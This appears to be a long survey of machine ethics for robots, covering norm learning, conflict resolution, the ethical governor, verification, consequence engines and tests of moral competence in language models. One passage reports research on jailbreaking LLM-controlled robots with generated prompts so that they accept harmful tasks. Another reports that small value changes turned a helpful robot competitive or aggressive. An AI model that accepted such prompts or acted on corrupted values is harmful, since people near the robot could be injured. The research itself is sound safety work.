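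Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by watching, because people who comply with them usually do nothing visible. A soldier who holds fire out of respect for the law looks the same as one who has no reason to shoot. Disapproval would reveal the prohibition, but only after someone had violated it, and violations are rarest in the well-behaved communities where one would most like to train a robot. Praise is also little help, since people rarely congratulate one another on not cheating. Learning by trial and error is unacceptable where the robot's errors could kill.

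Malle and colleagues object that standard machine-learning methods learn how to behave but do not learn norms as such. A robot trained this way can't state which norm it followed or detect that two norms conflict. Inverse reinforcement learning, one such method, infers people's goals from their behavior. In a classroom, an unmodified version would classify the teacher as breaking the norms, because the teacher does not behave like the students.

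Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, offer a method that does produce explicit norms. It gives each norm an interval [α, β]. The lower end, called belief, measures how far the evidence supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, measures how much support remains possible given the evidence against it. A robot that knows nothing starts at [0, 1]. After each observation, it updates both ends with the same formula, shown here for belief:

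new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief according to the new observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add to 1, and a larger p₂ gives the new witness more influence. Suppose the rubble robot is learning whether rescuers may start to dig without an order, and p₂ is 0.2. One rescuer digs without asking, which counts as full support, so the interval becomes [0.2, 1]. Another says this is not allowed, and the interval moves to [0.16, 0.8]. A third digs without asking, and it becomes [0.328, 0.84]. If a bystander of doubtful reliability then says it is forbidden, the robot can lower p₂ to 0.05, and the interval shifts only to about [0.31, 0.80].

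The interval narrows with each witness, even when the witnesses disagree, so its width reflects how much evidence the robot has. Its center reflects which way the evidence leans. Neither measures how strongly people demand the norm. A high, narrow interval for "one must be quiet here" means the robot has good evidence that the norm exists, but the norm may still be mild.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents moving from a library into a boardroom. One always had its correct location, while the other's location was uncertain near the door. Among the human participants, 42 percent had said that talking was permitted in the library. The agent with the correct location ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64], which includes that figure. The other agent ended with a narrower interval of [0.57, 0.78], which excludes it, because some of the boardroom evidence had been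 counted towards the library. This is worrying for a military robot because an error in recognising the context made the agent's estimate wrong while also making it more certain.

The "observations" in this test were participants' yes-or-no answers about what is permitted. They included explicit statements that an action was not permitted, which a robot would rarely get by watching. The test thus supports the method of combining evidence but doesn't show how a robot could find evidence about prohibitions. Malle and colleagues conclude that observation will not be enough. They recommend that designers supply a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, which the robot then updates through instruction, observation and questions.

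### When norms conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, propose a way for a robot that has the right norms but can't obey all of them to choose which to break. They describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. They write the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One such norm is "Always: no human is injured". Each norm has a weight that represents its importance.

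The algorithm converts each norm into a small automaton that tracks whether events so far are compatible with the norm. At every time step the robot chooses a physical action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and costs the robot the norm's weight. The total violation cost is

Viol = Σ γᵗWₜ, summed over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

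where Wₜ is the combined weight of the norms suspended at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later violations count for less. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. It computes this before it starts to act, for every state that it might reach, so an unlucky outcome does not leave it without a plan. Because it never has to derive further obligations from a contradiction, one conflict cannot make everything obligatory.

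Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not interrupt people (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and prevent injury to humans (40,000). When the robot found broken glass, it vacuumed it up, because the resulting damage to itself carried a penalty of 200, while ignoring the glass for even one step carried an expected penalty of at least 5,001. That figure combines a 12.5 percent chance that the human would walk in and get hurt (40,000 × 0.125) with 1 for the dirty floor.

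When the robot could instead warn the human, who might be on the phone, it gave the warning and left the glass on the floor forever. The expected cost was 103.96, of which 100 was for never cleaning. The robot's choice depends on the discount factor γ, a seemingly technical setting, which was 0.99. At 0.996, permanent neglect would add 250 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

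The same method applies to the rubble case. Suppose the radio link is permanently down and the robot has three norms: reach the child (weight 100), reach the older adult (80), and do not dig without an order (30). The weights are invented, and for simplicity each violation counts once.

| Option | Norms violated | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dig left, to the child | Reach the adult; no digging without an order | 80 + 30 = 110 |
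| Dig right, to the adult | Reach the child; no digging without an order | 100 + 30 = 130 |
| Wait for an order | Reach the child; reach the adult | 100 + 80 = 180 |

The robot digs towards the child. If the adult's weight rises above 100, it digs towards the adult. If the two weights are equal, the algorithm accepts either direction, so the robot could choose at random. If the weight on waiting for an order rises above 100, the robot waits and both people die. The adult's weight doesn't affect the choice between waiting and digging towards the child, because the adult dies either way.

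Probabilities can also reverse the choice. Suppose that digging left has a 70 percent chance of reaching the child in time, and digging right has a 90 percent chance of reaching the adult. Digging left then has a penalty of 80 + 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 140, while digging right has a penalty of 100 + 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 138. The robot now goes to the adult, although a difference of 2 is too small to defend as meaningful.

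Even the wording of a norm has moral consequences. In the full algorithm, the norm "always: the child is alive" adds a penalty of 100 at every step after the child's death. If the floor collapses after 20 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, those penalties add up to about 8,179. The penalty for digging without an order for 20 steps is about 546. The robot would then let both people die only if the weight on waiting for an order exceeded about 449, instead of 100.

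The robot's moral choices therefore depend mostly on the weights, which the algorithm takes as given. Malle and colleagues propose basing them on normative demand, but ranking words such as "suggested" and "required" shows only which norm is stronger. Adding up the weights of violated norms requires knowing how many times stronger one norm is than another. In the vacuum robot's case, a weight of 200 for damage and 40,000 for injury implies that the robot would accept up to a 0.5 percent chance of injuring someone to avoid one instance of damage to itself. Someone would have to justify that number, because it can't be derived from surveys that only rank words by strength.

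The method also requires the robot to know all the transition probabilities, which it would not know under rubble. The computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step the robot can keep or suspend each norm, so three norms give eight combinations and twenty give more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest finding heuristics that pick out the relevant norms, but the robot would then again have to recognize its context.

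### When the community is wrong

A community's norms can be bad and still meet the definition. For example, the soldiers at the checkpoint might belong to an abusive unit that routinely shoots anyone who ignores two orders to stop and ridicules members who hesitate. Because the soldiers follow the instruction to shoot and demand that their comrades follow it too, it is a norm. A robot that learned it perfectly would shoot the deaf farmer and still be norm-competent with respect to that unit.

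The evidence from which the robot learns norms would not show that shooting is wrong either. Instruction, behavior and disapproval would all favor shooting. The victims would suffer visibly, but Malle and colleagues treat harm to others as a sign of a violated prohibition when the harmful behavior is rare, and in this unit it is common.

Some people will try to corrupt a learning robot, as users did when they taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post abuse. Malle and colleagues reply that human children face bad teachers too, and they would rely on the rest of the community to compensate. They add that people need some way to correct a robot that goes wrong. Their reply is plausible when the bad teachers are a minority, but in the abusive unit they are the whole local community, and nobody there would correct the robot.

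The hybrid approach offers better protection, because the robot would arrive with the law of war already among its norms, but it also lets robots update existing norms. If the robot starts with an interval of [0, 0.05] for "it is permitted to shoot a person who ignores two orders to stop" and uses the updating formula with p₂ at 0.2, the interval rises to about [0.89, 0.90] after the robot has watched ten soldiers treat such shootings as permitted. The prohibition would remain only if designers exempted it from learning or gave the unit's behavior almost no weight. With either measure, someone outside the unit decides which norms are fixed, and the robot can't learn that a fixed norm was mistaken.

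Another reply is to choose a larger community. The definition doesn't specify whose norms count, and the unit is part of an army, a state and an international legal order that forbid what it does. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* uses experiments and a computational model to study how people infer whether a norm applies to everyone or only to certain groups, so learning a norm's scope may be possible in principle. But a robot could correctly infer that the shooting norm belongs to one unit without having any reason to reject it. Appealing to the larger community also fails if that community is unjust.

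Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* defines morality as a set of objective norms, which may be grounds for criticising a particular society's norms and may not exist in the minds or behavior of any population. If that is right, no amount of observation guarantees that a robot will find them. Someone who doubts that objective norms exist can still object to the unit, for instance because its victims never accepted its rules, but that objection also relies on a standard other than what the unit follows and demands.

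The objection therefore shows that learning a community's norms is not enough to make a robot act well, but it is less damaging to the idea of representing norms explicitly. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) argues that norms written in logic are easier to interpret than learned rewards. An inspector could find "permitted to shoot after two ignored orders" in the checkpoint robot's list of norms and remove it before the robot acted on it. If the robot had only learned to imitate the soldiers, the inspector might not discover the rule until the robot shot someone. This safeguard depends on the inspector belonging to a different chain of command from the unit that taught the robot.

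## Methods for choosing an action within moral limits

A robot with an acceptable set of norms needs a mechanism that applies them before it acts. Kasenberg and Scheutz do this with weighted norms written in temporal logic. Researchers have also built programs that veto a proposed action, prove that it satisfies a moral principle, simulate its results, or compare it with rules written in plain English.

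### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known veto for armed robots. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* as a program placed between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set bounds.

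The governor receives the proposed action, a classification of the target with a certainty value, and a list of constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, written as a logical formula. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war can be changed only with a special two-key permission, while those from the rules of engagement vary by mission.

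The governor first checks the prohibitions and blocks the shot if any of them applies. It then checks the obligations and blocks the shot unless at least one requires it, so the robot cannot attack even a lawful target unless a rule requires the attack. If the action passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that destroys the target with the least collateral damage. A table sets how much damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. At level 2, for instance, the governor accepts low collateral damage but not medium.

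Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated drone whose default was to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries count as cultural landmarks. In the other, a convoy was passing between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. A rule required the drone to attack convoys, and the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. The weapon statistics and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism runs but not that the deaths in the taxi would be proportionate.

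Now suppose the robot in the checkpoint case proposes to fire. Its army has prohibited attacks on civilians and requires the robot to stop any armed attacker who comes within 30 meters of the hut. The person is 25 meters away and nobody else is near. The army has also set a threshold of certainty below which the robot may not treat anyone as a target. With invented numbers, the same scene can come out in three ways:

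| Classification of the person | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, certainty 0.85 | 0.80 | The governor lets the robot fire |
| Attacker, certainty 0.85 | 0.90 | The robot holds fire and looks for more evidence, perhaps by switching on the light |
| Civilian, certainty 0.85 | 0.80 | The governor blocks the shot |

The person in every row could be the same farmer with a shovel. In the first row, the robot kills him without breaking any of its rules, because the governor gets its only information about him from the sensors and classifier. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate target identification is a "major assumption" of their research. Arkin's larger claim, that robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers, depends on the same assumption.

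Like other safety devices, the governor needs a safe state to fall back on, so it would be no help to the rubble robot.

The US Army Research Office supported the work, but Arkin told the science writer Hyman that he had received little or no feedback after handing it in and did not know whether the Pentagon would use it. Arkin told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

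### Proving that an action satisfies a moral principle

The governor adds up collateral damage regardless of how it comes about, a difference that many people think matters. They accept a bombing that kills civilians near an arms factory more readily than one that kills the same number to break the enemy's morale. The doctrine of double effect is an old attempt to state the difference. It permits actions with both good and bad effects only under certain conditions.

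Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned these conditions into statements that a computer can try to prove. An action passes if:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its net benefit exceeds a set threshold, γ;
- the agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not the means of producing the good ones.

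They add that the agent must wish it did not have to act, but left this condition out of the program because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances is hard to automate.

To test whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the program removes the people and things involved in the harm from its description of the situation and checks whether the good effect would still occur. If not, the harm is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. Without that person, the switch still saves the two, so the death is a side effect and the program permits the action. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. Without that person, nothing stops the trolley,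 so the program rejects the action. Each scenario used about 40 formulas, and none of the reported computations took much more than a second.

The programmers specified in both scenarios that the agent ought to save the two people, and the agent's intention followed from that obligation. A robot in the field would need another source for its obligations.

The test for means gives an odd result in the checkpoint case. Suppose the person is an attacker, and the robot kills him to protect the soldiers. If the program removes him from the situation, the soldiers are still safe, because nobody is attacking them. His death therefore seems to count as a side effect, although killing him was how the robot protected them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt. The doctrine can also rule actions out without choosing among those that remain.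 In the rubble case, it would let the robot dig in either direction, since neither death helps to save the other person.

The 2017 system cannot handle uncertainty, which is most of the problem at the checkpoint, although *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a way to add degrees of uncertainty to this kind of logic. The system also needs access to the robot's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An inspector can't tell the cars apart by watching them. If a car's software is a black box, the inspector can only let it report its intentions and hope that the report is honest.

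Someone must choose a moral principle before the computer can prove anything, and the logic doesn't require that principle to be double effect. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) note in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that researchers have used the same formal language for several versions of double effect and for virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express.

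### Checking the program before it runs

Verification can check every decision a program could make before the robot has to decide, whereas a proof about one action is produced during the decision. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues developed this approach for Ethan, a system described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Ethan takes over when the robot's ordinary procedures don't apply. A separate planner supplies possible plans, each labeled with the ethical principles it affects, and Ethan ranks them under a policy written for that context.

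For example, a planner at the checkpoint might propose firing, retreating or waking the soldiers. The first plan is labelled "may kill a civilian", the second "leaves the soldiers unprotected", and the third "disobeys the order to let them rest". If the policy ranks disobedience as the least serious violation, Ethan wakes the soldiers.

Dennis and her colleagues then used a model checker, a tool that works through every way a program can run. They verified that whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated a principle, every other available plan was worse according to the policy. This is stronger evidence than testing, because a tester might never try the one combination of plans that makes the program fail. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that such a tool can check the actual program instead of a simplified model of it, if the tool can determine all the program's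 executions.

The guarantee doesn't cover the policy or the labels. If the planner fails to label firing as a risk to civilians, Ethan could choose to fire and still satisfy everything the checker verified. The properties engineers prove are often about what the robot believes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which recommends the same kind of checking for robots in dangerous places, gives the example that the robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property while in the wrong building.

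*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) presents a theorem that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent complies with a non-trivial set of rules. The theorem does not affect Ethan much, because engineers can keep a particular program small enough to check. But it gives them a reason to put consequential decisions in a small, explicit component, as *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends, rather than in a large learned network.

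### The consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield built a robot with a consequence engine, which simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The engine predicts how each action open to the robot would affect the robot and the people. If the people would be equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is safest for the people.

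Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the engine in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. They designated part of the floor as a hole. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot with the engine moved to intercept it. When two headed for the hole at once, the robot failed to save either in 14 of 33 trials. In the other 19, it saved one or, occasionally, both.

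Many of the failures happened because the robot kept changing its choice. It repeated its simulations as it moved, and when two dangers were similar, a slight shift in position could reverse the ranking. The robot then turned from one to the other until it was too late for both. The rubble robot could fail in the same way if it began digging on the left, recalculated and switched to the right. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is less prone to this because it computes a complete policy before the robot acts. A simpler remedy would be a rule that the robot keeps its first choice unless something important changes.

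The other weakness is the simulation. The engine in these trials had to predict only simple robots on a flat floor, but a useful prediction at the checkpoint would have to include what the person with the long object intends. Verification cannot solve this problem. According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), Dennis and her colleagues created a language for writing consequence engines that a model checker can verify, but the checker examines how the engine chooses among predicted outcomes, not whether the predictions are true.

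Vanderelst and Winfield showed a different problem in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), where small changes turned a helpful robot against the person it had been helping. In their laboratory version of the shell game, a player had to guess where a prize was, and a humanoid robot that knew the answer intervened when it predicted a wrong guess. One small change to how the robot valued the predicted outcomes made it competitive, so that it pursued its own gain at the player's expense. Another made it aggressive, so that it tried to make the player lose.

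The same predictions served all three purposes, since a robot that can work out how to protect someone can also work out how to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse and that governments need to legislate. Their experiments don't show that a robot would become aggressive by accident, but the danger is serious for a weapon, because an enemy or a rogue unit that gained access to the values wouldn't have to build anything new.

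### Learning from the reason it missed

The methods described so far assume that someone can write down the rules or values in advance. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding some results and penalising others, avoids this assumption but usually leaves no record of why the program acts as it does. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose that the robot learn its ordinary task from rewards and its moral rules from a critic who states reasons.

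Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls in too. The robot can learn two rules:

δ₁: someone is on the bridge → wait

δ₂: someone is drowning → rescue them

At each step, the robot identifies the morally relevant facts and the rules they trigger. If no move is compatible with all of these rules, the robot follows the rule with the highest priority, or a random one if it has no priorities yet. A filter called a shield then removes every move that conflicts with the chosen rule.

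Suppose a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning, and the robot happens to choose δ₁ and waits. A "moral judge", either a human or a program, then tells the robot that it should have carried out a rescue because someone was drowning. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it and ranks it above the rule it followed, so that δ₂ takes priority over δ₁ in such cases from then on. This method is attractive because people already criticise one another in this way, so the judge doesn't need to invent numerical weights.

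Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first such agent and ran it 1,000 times in a simulated bridge world, with a program as the judge. The agent delivered the package in every run and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody fell into the water. It also pushed people off the bridge in 44 runs, the same number in which it detected a conflict between its two rules.

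Another agent, which learned everything from rewards, did better in this world. It met its rescue duty in all 874 runs where somebody fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still rescue someone before they drowned. It had also learned where one person was going to fall and went there beforehand, which helps only if people keep falling in the same place.

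Dargasz defends the reason-based agent's priority by arguing that the judge did not know how long a person could survive in the water. That is a fair defense of the judge, but the agent followed the same rule when the danger changed. She started 1,000 runs in the dilemma itself, with a 50 percent chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When the drowning person's chance of dying at each step rose from 10 to 30 percent, the agent's successful rescues fell from 761 to 413, while the number of times it pushed someone in barely changed, from 456 to 450. A priority that ignores probabilities would be just as crude in the rubble case. One reproach for not choosing the child could commit the robot to choosing the child in every later case, even if it had almost no chance of reaching the child.

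Correct reasoning did not guarantee the intended behavior either. Under the judge's interpretation, δ₁ required the robot to stay off an occupied bridge. But the component that carried out the rule had been trained with penalties for pushing people, so the robot walked onto the bridge and only avoided collisions. During rescues, the robot went to the nearest person first, who might be someone it had just pushed in. Having the judge repeat the reason would not help, because the robot's reasoning already included it. The fault was in the rewards, which a programmer had written separately.

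### Written rules for robots that run on language models

Robots controlled by large language models can be given rules in ordinary English. *AutoRT* (Ahn and colleagues, 2024) presents Google DeepMind's system for directing a fleet of robots. One model described the robot's camera images, and a language model proposed tasks, checked them against a "robot constitution" and discarded those that broke it. The first rules came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, including the law that a robot may not injure a human being. More practical rules excluded tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. Over seven months, the robots carried out about 77,000 trials in office buildings. In addition to the constitution, the engineers limited the force in the robots' joints and kept a human supervisor in sight with a switch to turn them off.

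In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write constitutions for robots. They used models to generate undesirable situations from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then derived rules from those situations. An automatic process amended the rules to allow for exceptions. They also released ASIMOV, a benchmark that measures how often a model agrees with people about which actions are acceptable. With the best generated constitution, models agreed with people 84.3 percent of the time, more than with human-written rules or no rules.

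This suggests that detailed rules drawn from real accidents help. Even so, the best combination disagreed with human judgment in almost one case in six. That may be tolerable when a wrong answer means the robot refuses to pick up a cup, but it would not be for a robot with a gun. The benchmark tests judgments about described or pictured situations, which is easier than noticing a danger while moving. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, partly addresses this limitation by testing whether models recognise when to step in, using generated videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous.

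People can also use prompts to bypass such robots' rules. Robey and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), used automatically generated prompts to make three systems, including a commercial robot dog, accept harmful tasks they would normally reject. A constitution written in English covers far more situations than the governor's formulas, but a model checker cannot check every way a large network might interpret it. A robot that could kill would be safer if the written rules served as an additional filter and a simpler program had the final veto.

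### Refusing an order

Robots also receive bad instructions from their legitimate users. In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Scheutz gave a robot a series of checks to apply before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey, and whether the action is permissible. If a check fails, the robot can say which one, so the person knows whether to wait, explain or find someone with more authority.

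In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood on a table and a person told it to walk past the edge. It declined because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that this was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and the robot walked off the table into his hands. In another demonstration, a person told the robot to turn off its obstacle detection, and it refused because he lacked the authority to give that order.

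The promise to catch the robot changed its beliefs about what would happen, and the order became acceptable. The robot needs this flexibility because it may refuse an order on the basis of a false belief. Suppose the rubble robot refuses to cross because its damaged camera shows a gap where there is really a dark slab. If the team leader can see the slab from another angle, the robot should accept the correction, or the person on the far side may die needlessly. But a robot that always accepts corrections can be deceived. Someone at the checkpoint could tell the armed robot that the farmer is a known attacker, and the permissibility check would then pass. The robot should therefore weigh a correction according to who is speaking and what would happen if they were wrong. The robot's power to refuse also affects how much control people have over it.

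A robot can sometimes change its plan instead of refusing. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a kitchen robot that has to bring someone a knife. Before each action, the robot compares the scene with situations stored in its memory. Approaching a person from behind with a knife most resembles a scene in which someone attacks another person with a baseball bat, with a similarity score of 0.4465, compared with 0.4285 for a scene in which someone surprises a friend with flowers. Because the closest match is objectionable, the robot adds a spoken warning to its plan. With the warning, the closest match is a cook warning others while carrying a hot saucepan, and the robot proceeds.

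This is a proof of concept with three stored scenes, and the bat and the flowers had similar scores. If the flowers had scored slightly higher, the robot would have approached the person silently with the knife.

### Perception and the choice of values

Each of these methods can work as designed and still choose the wrong action if its description of the world is false. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that reduces its surroundings to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree uses these facts to score six possible actions on seven duties, and a principle derived from ethicists' judgments ranks the actions. If the robot wrongly records a refusal, it may warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, even though every later step worked correctly.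 A misidentified shovel would cause the same problem for the governor, Ethan or a constitution that forbids harming civilians.

Better sensors would reduce such errors, but someone must still choose the rules or values. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms, and the program has to find an agreement among them. In the example, legality ranks first among the values. The house calls the police under one method of comparing sets of values, but under another method not calling them is equally acceptable, even though the ranking is the same. The designers therefore have to choose the method of comparison as well as the ranking.

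Specialists have not agreed on a moral theory for making such choices. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines and described the choice of theory as challenging. Two philosophers and a computer scientist tried to classify the machines by the theory each used, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four of the papers describing them.

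## How to test whether a machine is morally competent

One way to test a machine's moral competence is to compare it with people. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a moral Turing test, the judge asks only moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell its answers from a person's.

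### The case against imitation

*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) argues that such a test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reasoning badly towards an answer that sounds right. Suppose two rubble robots both say they chose between the voices at random. One did, but the other always turns left because its program lists that direction first. Their answers are identical, but the family of the person on the right would have good reason to complain about the second robot.

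Imitating people is also a poor goal, because people make moral mistakes, especially when they are tired or afraid. A machine that perfectly copied a frightened soldier would shoot the farmer as often as the soldier would.

Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, in which designers build a system whose decisions are open to inspection and explicitly based on norms, then check those decisions directly. This suits a small program such as Ethan, but nobody can yet read a list of norms out of a large language model. Testers of robots that run on such models still depend heavily on behavior, so they need to work out which behavior would be good evidence of moral competence.

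### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, took up that question in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Their definition of competence is narrower than Malle and Scheutz's five elements and mostly concerns judgment. Co-author and philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that researchers had credited models with "moral expertise" when no test for that capacity existed. He doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be.

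The distinction matters for safety because a machine that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons will probably fail when circumstances change. If the checkpoint robot spares farmers because the farmers in its training images wore straw hats, it will probably not spare a farmer who isn't wearing one.

Haas and colleagues name three difficulties in testing for competence. One is that language models have absorbed much of the internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be a copy. Moore and Gottlieb call this the facsimile problem in their lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*. The remedy is to write new questions designed to catch a model that relies on resemblance. The slides give two versions of a case in which a man's father helps him and his wife have a child, which makes the man the child's half-brother. In one, the father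 insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband, who doesn't know that he is infertile. In the other, the father donates sperm through a clinic, and everyone knows and consents. A model that merely matched the story to familiar discussions of incest might condemn both.

Another difficulty, which they call moral multidimensionality, is that many features of a situation can matter, and which ones do depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They propose writing questions in which testers can swap both relevant and irrelevant features. A competent model should change its answer only in response to the relevant swaps. They would also vary the wording and format, because such changes can alter a model's answers even when the question is the same. In one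 case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of picking from a list.

The last difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms differ across cultures and areas of life, so there may be no single set of correct answers. Haas and colleagues suggest that the solution may be an international effort to write tests for particular cultures, which would involve politics as well as science.

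Swapping features is a sensible way to look for a machine's reasons without examining its internals. If an answer changes when, and only when, a relevant fact changes, the fact is probably influencing it. But this tests only the features that somebody thought to vary, so a tester would miss the effect of the straw hat unless they suspected it.

### What the language-model studies found

In *Discerning What Matters* (2026, first released in 2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues studied whether models can find the morally relevant features of a case for themselves. They gave twelve cases from published collections to six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3). In one case, which resembles the rubble case, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine for either a young child or an elderly patient. The description contains almost nothing except this conflict,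 so the writer has already decided what matters.

The models and members of the public each had to pick out the relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. On picking out relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human answers on a log-odds scale, so a rater would prefer its answer to a human one about 58 percent of the time.

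The researchers then wrote twelve new cases from unpublished narratives, removing morally loaded words and surrounding the relevant facts with irrelevant details. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the human answer on that task fell from about 53 to 41 percent. All six models still did about as well as people at attaching reasons to features and drawing conclusions.

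This is worrying for robots, which always have to find the relevant features for themselves, but the experiment has limits. The published cases might have been in the models' training data, so the two sets of cases may have differed in more than presentation. The researchers used GPT-4o to revise the new cases, which could have favored it. They also picked the best human answer to each case, so the models were compared with better-than-average answers. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than the public. Either philosophical training gives little advantage on such cases, or ordinary raters don't notice the advantage, in which case their ratings are a doubtful measure of moral skill.

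Few other studies test this ability directly. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models:

| What the papers did | Number of the 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Assessed the quality of the model's reasoning | 27 |
| Tested how it weighs morally relevant features | 23 |
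| Used some form of moral Turing test | 7 |
| Used anything other than text | 5 |
| Tested whether it knows when it needs more information | 3 |

By their count, only one paper required a model to extract the moral details from a raw stream of information. Haas and colleagues' definition of competence requires that the justification a model gives be what actually produced its verdict, but none of the papers checked this. Snoswell and colleagues also object to reference answers on principle, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

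*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning, so it doesn't need a single right answer for each scenario. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, weighted from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (essential). The model advises a person in about 59 percent of the scenarios and makes the decision itself in the rest. Another language model checks whether the response meets each criterion. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100.

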